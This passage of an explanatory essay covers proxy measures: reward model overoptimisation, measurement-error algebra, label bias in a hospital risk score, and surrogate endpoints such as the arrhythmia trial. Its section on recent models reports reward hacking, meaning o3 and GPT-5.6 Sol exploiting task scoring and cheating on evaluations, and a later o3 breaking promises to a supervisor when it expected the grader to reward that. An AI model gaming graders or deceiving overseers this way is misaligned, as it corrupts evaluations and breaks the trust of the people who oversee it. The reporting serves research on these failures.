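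They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With the starting score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

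best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at d = α/β. The other curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Meanwhile, the proxy's score kept climbing. This is overoptimisation, and a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

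Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The main caveat is that this experiment treated the scores of a reward model, the gold model, as the truth. In the earlier notation, H equals V by construction, so the curves show only the effect of the reward model's learning error (U − H). Raters' mistakes would be an additional source of error. The gold model and the proxies were also the same type of network, so the proxies' scores may have matched the gold model's more closely than they would have matched people's.

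Later work suggests that the pattern does not depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons and found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted. It again used a stand-in for the true target, in this case GPT-4's judgement. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was at most part of the problem. RLHF Book describes the same pattern recurring in practice, with the training reward rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

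### Reward hacking in recent models

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. Three years later, the evaluation group METR was regularly finding models that did manipulate one. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 eventually exploited the scoring in every run of one research-engineering task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in the set of tasks that included this one as in another set. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. In a small reproduction, *Reproducing METR’s RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 exploited the scoring in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced the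 number to 3.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Across eight settings, the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%, depending on the pair. The average rise was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. In one non-programming setting, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link when the customer was angry.

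These models were not in training during the tests, so whatever they had learned carried over to new tasks. Some of the increase probably reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it.

By June 2026 the behaviour was frequent enough to spoil one of METR's measurements, which estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails half the time. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model broke the rules, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

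| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. A benchmark score is a proxy for ability, and here the error was too large for the score to be very useful. The rate of cheating is also uncertain, because METR can count only the cheating it detects and the wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats.

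### Does training teach the task or the grader?

A model might exploit its reward because it has learned a few specific tricks, or because it has learned to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

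Researchers from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research tested whether a model follows the automatic grader or its users. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader scores one style of code higher and users prefer another, and trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the style its documents say the grader scores higher more often than the other copy does, the model is following the grader. The researchers didn't simply state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

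*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests four versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was clear on some evaluations and weak or mixed on others. When the documents used in the test described a conflict between what users and OpenAI's leadership want, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about what people want.

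The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
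| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when the documents said that honesty would be rewarded. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader, without making the model dishonest in general. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. In one model, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned tampering, so the training seems to have taught at least the first model something broader than how to tamper with tests.

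The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions tested had no safety training. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. But if the result holds more widely, then unlike the hospital model, which no longer predicts cost once it is retrained to predict illness, a reward-seeking model trained on a corrected reward may behave well while that reward applies and then follow the errors of the next grader.

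## Can one account of measurement error describe both?

Statisticians have studied mismeasured variables since the 1880s. Their classification of errors fits both models trained on hospital bills and models trained on human ratings. With a few lines of algebra, it also shows how much we can lose from a bad choice and how unfair a score can be.

### Classical, systematic and differential error

In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) explain the main types of error using a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy. Women who took iron had haemoglobin levels 6.9 grams per litre higher, on average, than women who took a placebo. Nab and colleagues took this as the true difference and simulated 50,000 small trials that measured haemoglobin in capillary blood, which is easier to take but gives less accurate readings.

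Classical error is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the true level or the treatment. Systematic error depends on the true level, and in the simulation the test read 5% too high for everyone. Differential error depends on the group, and in that simulation the test read 5% too high only for the women who took iron. The simulations of systematic and differential error also included noise.

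| Error in the blood test | Average estimated effect (truth: 6.9) | Trials that missed the real effect | False alarms if iron did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 20% | 5% |
| Classical | 6.9 | 38% | 5% |
| Systematic | 7.2 | 37% | 5% |
| Differential | 13.3 | 0.1% | 48% |

A 5% error can nearly double the effect because it applies to the whole haemoglobin level, which is about 120. It therefore adds about 6 to one side of the comparison, when the true difference was only 6.9.

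In symbols, Nab and colleagues write the recorded value as U = θ₀ + θ₁V + noise. Subtracting V gives

e = θ₀ + (θ₁ − 1)V + noise.

The error is classical if θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1, systematic if either has another value, and differential if the θs differ between groups.

The hospital's label had differential error with respect to race, and probably with respect to the care programme. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the hospital data with need and cost as yes-or-no outcomes. Among patients without high need, 64% of those enrolled in the programme had high costs, compared with 37% of those not enrolled. The researchers think closer supervision leads to more spending. Selection may also explain some of the gap, since the programme admitted people partly because the software predicted they would have high costs.

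### Why error in an outcome seemed harmless

Noise in an explanatory variable shrinks its estimated effect, which Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls the "iron law of econometrics". Classical noise in the outcome of a linear regression only makes the estimates less precise. *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020) observes that researchers have written a great deal about errors in explanatory variables but mostly ignored errors in outcomes. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, suggest another reason for the neglect. Many researchers believe that measurement error usually makes effects look smaller, so a large effect must be real. That belief can be wrong even when the error is non-differential, and badly wrong when it is differential.

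A yes-or-no outcome breaks the classical assumption immediately. If the truth is 1, the record can only be correct or too low, and if the truth is 0, it can only be correct or too high. The error therefore depends on V. Let p be the chance that a true 0 appears as a 1, and q the chance that a true 1 appears as a 0. If mistakes depend on nothing except V, then for cases with recorded facts x,

P(U = 1 | x) = p + (1 − p − q) · P(V = 1 | x).

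Hausman uses this formula for economic data, and Guerdan, Coston and colleagues use it for risk scores, with separate error rates for treated and untreated people. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on the automatic checkers that reward language models, uses the same error model and finds that the training signal shrinks by the factor 1 − p − q. As long as p + q is below 1, the errors bring the probabilities closer together but don't change their order. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, for example, true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.58 and 0.4.

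People working on very different problems reached the same formula, which is encouraging for a single account. But the formula covers the fairly harmless case, where the right option still ranks first.

### What a model learns from a faulty label

Suppose an analyst trains a flexible model on plenty of data, and training penalises the square of each prediction error. For each set of facts x, the model's prediction approaches the average label among cases with those facts, written E[U | x]. Since U = V + e,

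E[U | x] = E[V | x] + E[e | x].

For the hospital, x is a patient's insurance record. For a reward model trained on numerical ratings, x is a prompt and an answer. More data averages out the part of the error that x doesn't predict, but the model still learns the rest. Leaving race out of x doesn't remove the racial part of the error if past costs and visits can stand in for race.

*Checking the Checkers* makes a similar distinction for rewards. It calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Statisticians would call systematic errors differential. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors, for example by including the keyword, but not random ones.

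Reward models trained on comparisons also pick up consistent errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which the raters' state shifts the chance that they prefer one answer of a pair from 50% to 53%. Under the formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities, this moves the fitted difference in reward from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The shift is tiny for one pair, but if it recurs across a whole class of prompts, it gives one style of answer a steady advantage.

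Some experimental evidence supports treating the two kinds of error differently. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, note that earlier researchers assumed checking errors were random and concluded that such errors mostly just slow training. In their own arithmetic experiments, the result depended on the pattern of the errors rather than the overall error rate.

In practice, though, random error isn't always harmless. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after randomly swapping some of the preference labels. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved one model's average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers, and swapping about 33% did the same for a larger model. With half of the labels swapped, the data contain no information about preferences, so a perfect learner would give every answer the same score,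 but the actual model gave longer answers higher scores. A learner can therefore have a bias of its own, which is part of the learning gap and is left out of the equation for E[U | x].

### How much a wrong choice can cost

Suppose option a is best on the true target and option b is best on the proxy, so anyone who trusts the proxy picks b. Because b scores at least as high as a on the proxy,

V(b) + e(b) ≥ V(a) + e(a),

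and rearranging gives

V(a) − V(b) ≤ e(b) − e(a).

The left side is the regret, the true value lost by trusting the proxy. It can't exceed the difference between the two errors. Here is a made-up example with three options.

| Option | True value V | Error e | Proxy U | As a patient | As an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 3 | Very ill, but can't take time off work to see a doctor | Explains why the user's business plan will fail |
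| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Ill, with bills to match | Lists some risks of the plan |
| 3 | 3 | +1.5 | 4.5 | Less ill, but has many tests | Praises the plan |

The proxy ranks the options in exactly the wrong order. A hospital with one place to offer gives it to patient 3, and a model trained heavily on the reward praises the plan. In both cases, the regret is 5 − 3 = 2 and the bound is 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5. The bound exceeds the regret by 1.5 because option 3 scores 1.5 higher than option 1 on the proxy.

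The underrating of option 1 does more harm here than the overrating of option 3. Correcting only the overrating would make option 2 win, with a regret of 1, whereas correcting only the underrating would make option 1 win, with no regret. Work on rewards tends to concentrate on overrating. For instance, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a "reward gap" that is identical to e, but counts a case as reward hacking only if the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward. That definition would exclude a good answer that loses because raters dislike it, which is the closest counterpart to what happened to the hospital's Black patients.

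The same paper measures misalignment by the average absolute size of the gap. This can mislead when the task is to choose among options, because adding 10 points to every reward would greatly increase the measured misalignment without changing which option scores highest.

### How unfair a calibrated score can be

The same equation gives the unfairness of a score. Among people in group g with score s, the average true outcome is

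E[V | s, g] = E[U | s, g] − E[e | s, g].

If the score is calibrated within groups on the proxy, the average of U at each score is the same for groups A and B. Subtracting one group from the other leaves

E[V | s, A] − E[V | s, B] = −(E[e | s, A] − E[e | s, B]).

The gap in the true target is therefore the same size as the gap in average error, but with the opposite sign. At the hospital's cut-off, Black patients had one more chronic condition than white patients. If the score had been perfectly calibrated on cost, and cost had been converted into conditions, the average error there would have been one condition lower for Black patients.

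For a reward model, the groups can be kinds of answer, such as long and short. The reward is both the score and the proxy, so answers with the same reward have the same U and no calibration check is needed. If, among answers with a reward of 7, the average error is 1 point higher for long answers than for short ones, the long answers are on average 1 point worse.

Regret and unfairness both come from differences in e, and an error that is the same for everything causes neither. A single account needs this shared property. But either failure can occur without the other. Suppose bills understate illness by 0.5 for everyone in one group and are accurate for everyone else. A patient from that group with an illness of 5 still ranks above someone outside the group with an illness of 4, so the right person gets the place even though the score is biased. Errors that vary from person to person but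 have the same average in both groups at every score can cause the wrong people to get places without favouring either group.

Ties show the difference most clearly. If two patients are equally ill and there is only one place, choosing either causes no regret. But if the errors always settle such ties in favour of the same group, the ranking is still unfair to patients in the other group. A language model usually has many equally good ways to answer, and it doesn't matter to anyone if a checker always rejects one of them. This may be why Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives, where the checker rejects correct answers, had effects similar to random noise.

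### Two published models with the same equation

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work out what label bias does to linear regression. Let β be the coefficients that a regression on the true outcome would find. A regression on the proxy instead finds

(1 + γ)β + α,

where α describes how the error varies with the model's inputs when the true outcome is fixed, and γ how it varies with the true outcome when the inputs are fixed. (The paper defines the error as the true outcome minus the proxy, but its formula is correct for the proxy minus the true outcome, as used here.) In the vocabulary of measurement error, α is the differential part and γ is the systematic part. Unless the two cancel out, the model's prediction errors are correlated with its inputs, and its mean squared error on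 the true outcome rises.

The reward in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature s. With a weight of w on acceptability and 1 − w on s, its error is

e = (1 − w)s − (1 − w)V.

This is the error model of Mikhaeil and colleagues with s as an input, α = 1 − w for s, and γ = −(1 − w). A reward that favours confident answers and a label that favours people with easy access to doctors can therefore follow the same equation. The reward model is more restrictive because w fixes both coefficients.

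A numerical example in the same paper shows how a proxy that correlates well with the true target, as many of Pan and colleagues' did, can still rank the worst option highest. In the example, w = 0.6 and a model has three possible answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it at first | Acceptability V | Spurious feature s | Reward U | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
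| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Across the model's initial answers, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88. But the least acceptable answer gets the highest reward. Choosing it lowers acceptability by 0.5, just under the bound of 0.52. The bound depends on the errors of only two answers, one of which is so rare that it hardly affects the correlation.

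### Dollars are not illnesses

This algebra requires V and U to be on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the errors and the bound. If the proxy values in the three-patient example are doubled, they become 6, 8 and 9, and the errors become 1, 4 and 6. Every patient now looks overrated and the bound rises from 3.5 to 5, but the same patient gets the place and the regret is still 2. Halving the original values lowers the bound to 2.75. The size of e therefore can't be interpreted until someone has decided how much illness a dollar represents, or how much quality a point of reward does.

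A score that is calibrated on dollars may not be calibrated on dollars converted into illness, because converting the average bill usually gives a different result from averaging the converted bills. The two always agree only if the conversion is a straight line. The hospital's audit on cost therefore doesn't quite establish the condition required for the identity to hold.

Comparing rankings instead avoids the need for a common scale, but rankings can't distinguish a regret of 2 from a regret of 0.02.

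### The error can't be estimated from the proxy alone

Someone who sees only the proxy values 3, 4 and 4.5 can't tell whether the true values are 5, 4 and 3 or whether the proxy is perfect. More data of the same kind won't help, because any set of true values fits the data if the errors are chosen to match. Asking several people to rate each answer shows how much they disagree, but not the mistakes they share. Even the disagreement is ambiguous, because there may be one truth for everyone or a separate truth for each person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which applies measurement-error models to human labelling, treats this as an open question for each task.

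The direct solution is to measure V for some cases. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) explains that researchers can then examine the form of the error instead of assuming it. For differential error, Nab and colleagues need a sample that covers both treatment groups. Even then, *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) warns that the error in that sample may differ from the error in the trial researchers want to correct. Expert grades for one collection of answers may likewise be a poor guide to the errors in another.

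The alternative is to assume something about V, and Guerdan, Coston and colleagues show how this can work with the yes-or-no formula. If some patients certainly have no need, their predicted chance of high cost must equal p, so the lowest prediction is an estimate of p. Similarly, if some patients certainly do have a need, the highest prediction is an estimate of 1 − q. But if even the healthiest patients have some chance of being in need, the estimate of p will be too high, and we can't detect the error from the cost data.

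How serious this problem is depends on the subject. Mikhaeil and colleagues compare diabetes with crime. Blood tests show that about 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, against 16% of those with insurance, and a model that used this information predicted the disease well from diagnoses alone. No comparable test exists for crime, so the researchers conclude that predictions of crime based on arrests will always depend on what people assumed about crime beforehand. Both situations arise with language models, since an expert can check a proof but may not be able to say whether marriage advice was good.

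Even when nobody can measure V, we can work out how large the measurement error would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Li prove a simple rule for yes-or-no outcomes, which also applies to ratings. Suppose raters approve 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones, a ratio of 1.5. If long answers are no better, raters must be at least 1.5 times as likely to approve a long answer as a short one, either when both are good or when both are bad. A developer who finds that hard to believe has some reason to think the long answers are better.

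## When can a surrogate endpoint replace the outcome that matters?

Measurement-error equations describe how a proxy relates to the truth as things stand, but doctors often need to know the effect of a change, such as whether a drug that improves a patient's test results will also help the patient live longer. When a clinical trial uses an early or cheap measurement in place of the outcome patients care about, statisticians call the measurement a surrogate endpoint. Anyone who optimises a risk score or a reward faces a similar question, but medicine has decades of trials in which researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

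### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent premature heartbeats. Regulators licensed some drugs because they suppressed these heartbeats, though nobody knew whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

To find out, the trial's researchers recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and gave them one or more of three drugs (*Preliminary report*, 1989). In 1,727 of these patients, a heart recording showed that a drug had suppressed the beats. The researchers then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo. So a drug had already worked, as judged by the surrogate, in everyone who entered the comparison.

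Over an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died from an irregular heartbeat or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died from any cause.

Estimates of the wider death toll vary greatly. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) refers to thousands of lives lost, while *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) cites a figure of over 50,000 deaths for a single brand of flecainide.

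### The surrogate paradox and its three causes

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this kind of failure a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Other researchers use the term more loosely and require only that the surrogate and the outcome be positively associated, as premature beats and sudden death were.

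The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways this can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) summarises them as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. One is whether the treatment could do harm in a way that bypasses the surrogate. Warfarin, for example, prevents strokes in people with a certain heart condition, but it can also cause fatal bleeding, which a trial that counted only strokes would miss.

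A surrogate may also fail if it and the outcome have a common cause. A damaged heart might produce both premature beats and sudden death, and suppressing the beats would leave the damage untouched. But this can't fully explain the arrhythmia trial, because it would have made the drugs useless rather than lethal. Either the drugs did harm by another route or suppressing the beats was itself harmful. The extra deaths from irregular heartbeats suggest that the drugs disturbed the heart's rhythm in a way that a count of premature beats didn't capture.

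The remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in different patients from those whose outcomes depend on it. In a hypothetical example, half of all patients are type A, half are type B, and a drug affects survival only by suppressing premature heartbeats.

| Change, in percentage points | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on the chance of suppression | 0 | +80 | +40 |
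| Suppression's effect on the chance of survival | +40 | −10 | +15 |
| Drug's effect on the chance of survival | 0 | −8 | −4 |

The drug lowers survival by 4 points because it affects the surrogate only in patients it harms. An analyst who knew only the two averages would multiply them and expect the drug to raise survival by 6 points. Such a difference between patients is unlikely to explain the arrhythmia trial, because the drugs had suppressed the beats in every patient before the comparison began.

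### Prentice's criterion

The first formal test for a surrogate came out in the same year as the trial's preliminary results. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a surrogate for which a test of "does the treatment affect the surrogate?" would also be a valid test of "does the treatment affect the outcome?". Write Z for the treatment, and U and V for the surrogate and the true outcome. Prentice's main requirement is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome:

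P(V | U, Z) = P(V | U).

The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so P(V | U) must differ from P(V). Prentice wrote both conditions for rates of death or disease over time. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) puts them in this simpler form.

To see what the main requirement achieves, split the outcome by the level of the surrogate:

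P(V | Z) = Σ P(V | U = u, Z) · P(U = u | Z), summed over every level u.

If the criterion holds, the first factor no longer depends on Z. The treatment can then change the outcome only by changing how many patients are at each level of the surrogate, so a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure readings may work for comparing two blood pressure drugs, but they are unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which act on the heart in other ways. Smoking records could stand in for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but they would be no use in a trial of a drug meant to prevent the cancer directly.

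The criterion is hard to meet even for one kind of treatment. Prentice considered using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer in place of deaths in trials of screening. Screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without such a diagnosis, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Screening must also make no difference to the death rate among women with the diagnosis, so the definition has to exclude tumours that are less deadly if doctors find them early. A wider definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

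### How the criterion can hold while the surrogate misleads

Buyse and Molenberghs show that a treatment can change a surrogate that meets the criterion without affecting the outcome. Their artificial example has 500 patients in each group and a surrogate with three levels.

| Level of the surrogate | Chance of the outcome | Untreated patients | Treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 150 |
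| 1 | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 150 | 250 |

The treatment moves 100 patients up from the middle level and 100 down, and 280 patients in each group have the outcome. Prentice noticed that effects could cancel like this and thought that ruling it out would usually be harmless.

A small change to the numbers produces the full paradox. Suppose the outcome is recovery, the chance of recovery at level 1 rises from 50% to 70%, and ten of the treated patients move from level 0 to level 2. The average surrogate is now higher with treatment, at 1.24 against 1.20, but only 306 treated patients recover, compared with 340 untreated patients. Prentice's criterion still holds. Fewer treated patients recover because moving up from level 1 raises a patient's chance of recovery only a little, while moving down lowers it a lot.

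Hidden common causes make the criterion even less reliable. It compares treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value, but their underlying health may differ. A patient with few premature beats on placebo may have a healthy heart, while a patient with few on the drug may have a damaged heart and suppressed beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains that randomisation doesn't prevent this problem, because researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun. If the treated patients at each level of the surrogate are healthier than the untreated ones, their better health can hide a harmful effect of the drug.

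The data can also refute the criterion but never prove it. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate their methods with a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, which gradually destroys sight. Their surrogate was losing two lines on a vision chart within six months, and the true outcome was losing three lines within a year. By six months, 54% of patients on interferon had lost two lines, against 37% on placebo. By one year, 54% and 38% had lost three lines, so the surrogate had correctly shown the direction of the difference six months earlier.

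But among patients whose sight had held up at six months, 9 of 40 on interferon (22.5%) went on to lose three lines, against 9 of 65 on placebo (14%). That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't refute the criterion, but interferon could also be doing harm that the surrogate misses. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that validating a surrogate takes large numbers of patients.

### Principal, strong and consistent surrogates

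Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed comparing like with like in 2002. Each patient has two possible values of the surrogate, U₁ with the treatment and U₀ without it, and two possible outcomes, V₁ and V₀. A *principal surrogate* is one for which the treatment makes no difference to outcomes among patients whose surrogate it would not change:

P(V₁ | U₁ = U₀ = u) = P(V₀ | U₁ = U₀ = u) for every level u.

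This guarantees what Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, call causal necessity, which means that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. It rules out harm from the treatment to patients whose surrogate stays the same, but a drug could still suppress a patient's premature beats while damaging their heart. The condition is also hard to check, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody can observe that patient's surrogate both with and without it.

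For a *strong surrogate*, which Steffen Lauritzen defined in 2004, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. This rules out harmful effects that bypass the surrogate, but not the other two causes of the paradox. In the example with type A and type B patients, the drug affected survival only by suppressing beats, yet it still increased deaths.

Chen and colleagues therefore defined a *consistent surrogate* as one for which the paradox cannot occur. It is difficult to find out whether a given surrogate meets this definition. They worked out conditions under which a strong surrogate is also consistent, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) adds conditions that researchers can test using only observed data.

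An easier set of conditions to follow comes from work by Wu and others that Ma and colleagues describe. Let f₁(u) be the average outcome among treated patients with surrogate u, and f₀(u) the average among untreated patients. Suppose that f₀ rises with u, and that f₁(u) is at least as high as f₀(u) at every level. Suppose also that the treatment shifts the whole range of surrogate values upwards, so that at least as many treated as untreated patients exceed any given level. Then

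average of f₁ over treated patients ≥ average of f₀ over treated patients ≥ average of f₀ over untreated patients.

The left side is the average outcome with treatment and the right side is the average without it, so in a randomised trial the treatment can't do harm on average. The three-level example breaks the last condition, because the treatment leaves more patients at the lowest level.

Hsiao and Parast object to all such tests because researchers can check the conditions only in a study that has measured the true outcome, where they already know whether the treatment helped. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that fails one of them may still be safe to use.

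An improvement in the average outcome can also hide harm to individuals. Ma and colleagues construct an example that meets Prentice's criterion, in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never harms anyone. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points but harms 23.5% of the patients. Of the existing criteria they examined, only the strong surrogate criterion rules this out without further assumptions, and only when the surrogate has two levels.

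### Agreement across patients and agreement across trials

Most of these criteria concern a single trial. Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two measures that later researchers extended to several trials. One is the association between the surrogate and the outcome among patients on the same treatment. The other is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. A single trial gives only one such ratio, which is little evidence that the next trial will have the same one.

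With several trials, researchers can estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate (ΔU) and on the outcome (ΔV) in each trial, and see how well ΔU predicts ΔV. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in ΔV between trials that ΔU accounts for. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer, both of which predict the outcome well for individual patients.

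| | Drugs before surgery | Drugs after surgery, HER2-positive cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | No cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse |
| Outcome | Survival without relapse or other setbacks | Overall survival |
| Evidence | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 8 trials, 21,480 patients |
| Across patients | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Across trials | R² = 0.03 | R² = 0.85 |

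The hazard ratio means that patients with no cancer left at surgery had setbacks at less than half the rate of the others. But whether a new drug cleared the cancer in more patients was almost no help in predicting whether it would prevent setbacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this surrogate for early approval and asks for evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. The other surrogate is useful because it saves time. About a fifth of patients with HER2-positive cancer relapse or die within 6 years, whereas it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

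Common causes explain part of the disagreement, since low-risk patients tend to do well on both the surrogate and the outcome whatever drug they take. Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason may be that doctors act on the surrogate. If doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, those patients may catch up, and a drug that cleared fewer tumours can end up with the same survival as one that cleared more. This can happen even if the surrogate is a perfect link in the causal chain.

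In advanced bowel cancer, the time before a tumour grows was once an excellent surrogate for survival. The trial-level R² was 0.98 in ten trials from a period when patients had few options after their first treatment failed, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues attribute such declines to the growing number of treatments patients can receive after the surrogate event. They also warn that results from older drugs may not apply to a drug that works in a new way.

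A high R² doesn't guarantee safety, and a low one doesn't always mean danger. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues assume that treatment effects across trials follow a normal distribution. If a new trial finds an effect of s on the surrogate, the chance that the treatment harms patients is then

P(ΔV < 0 | ΔU = s) = Φ(−m(s) / τ),

where m(s) is the predicted effect on the outcome, τ is the typical size of the prediction error, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the predicted benefit is as large as τ, the chance of harm is 16%, and if it is twice as large, the chance is about 2%. A tight relationship can therefore leave some risk when the benefit is small. The same formula gives the smallest effect on the surrogate that keeps the chance of harm below a chosen limit.

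### How far can the relationship shift between studies?

Researchers often have only one earlier trial to learn from. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider an earlier Study A that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new Study B that measured only the surrogate. From Study A, they estimate the average outcome at each level of the surrogate, with one curve for treated patients and one for untreated patients. The usual approach is to assume that the same curves hold in Study B. Hsiao and colleagues instead generate many pairs of curves that differ from the originals by a limited amount, and use each pair to calculate a possible treatment effect in Study B.

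The *resilience probability* is the share of these effects that are negative. Despite the name, a high value is bad because it means the paradox is more likely. The *resilience bound* is a cautious estimate of the effect, based on the same results. If it is negative, the paradox is possible. The *resilience set* contains the curves for which the bound stays above a level the researchers choose.

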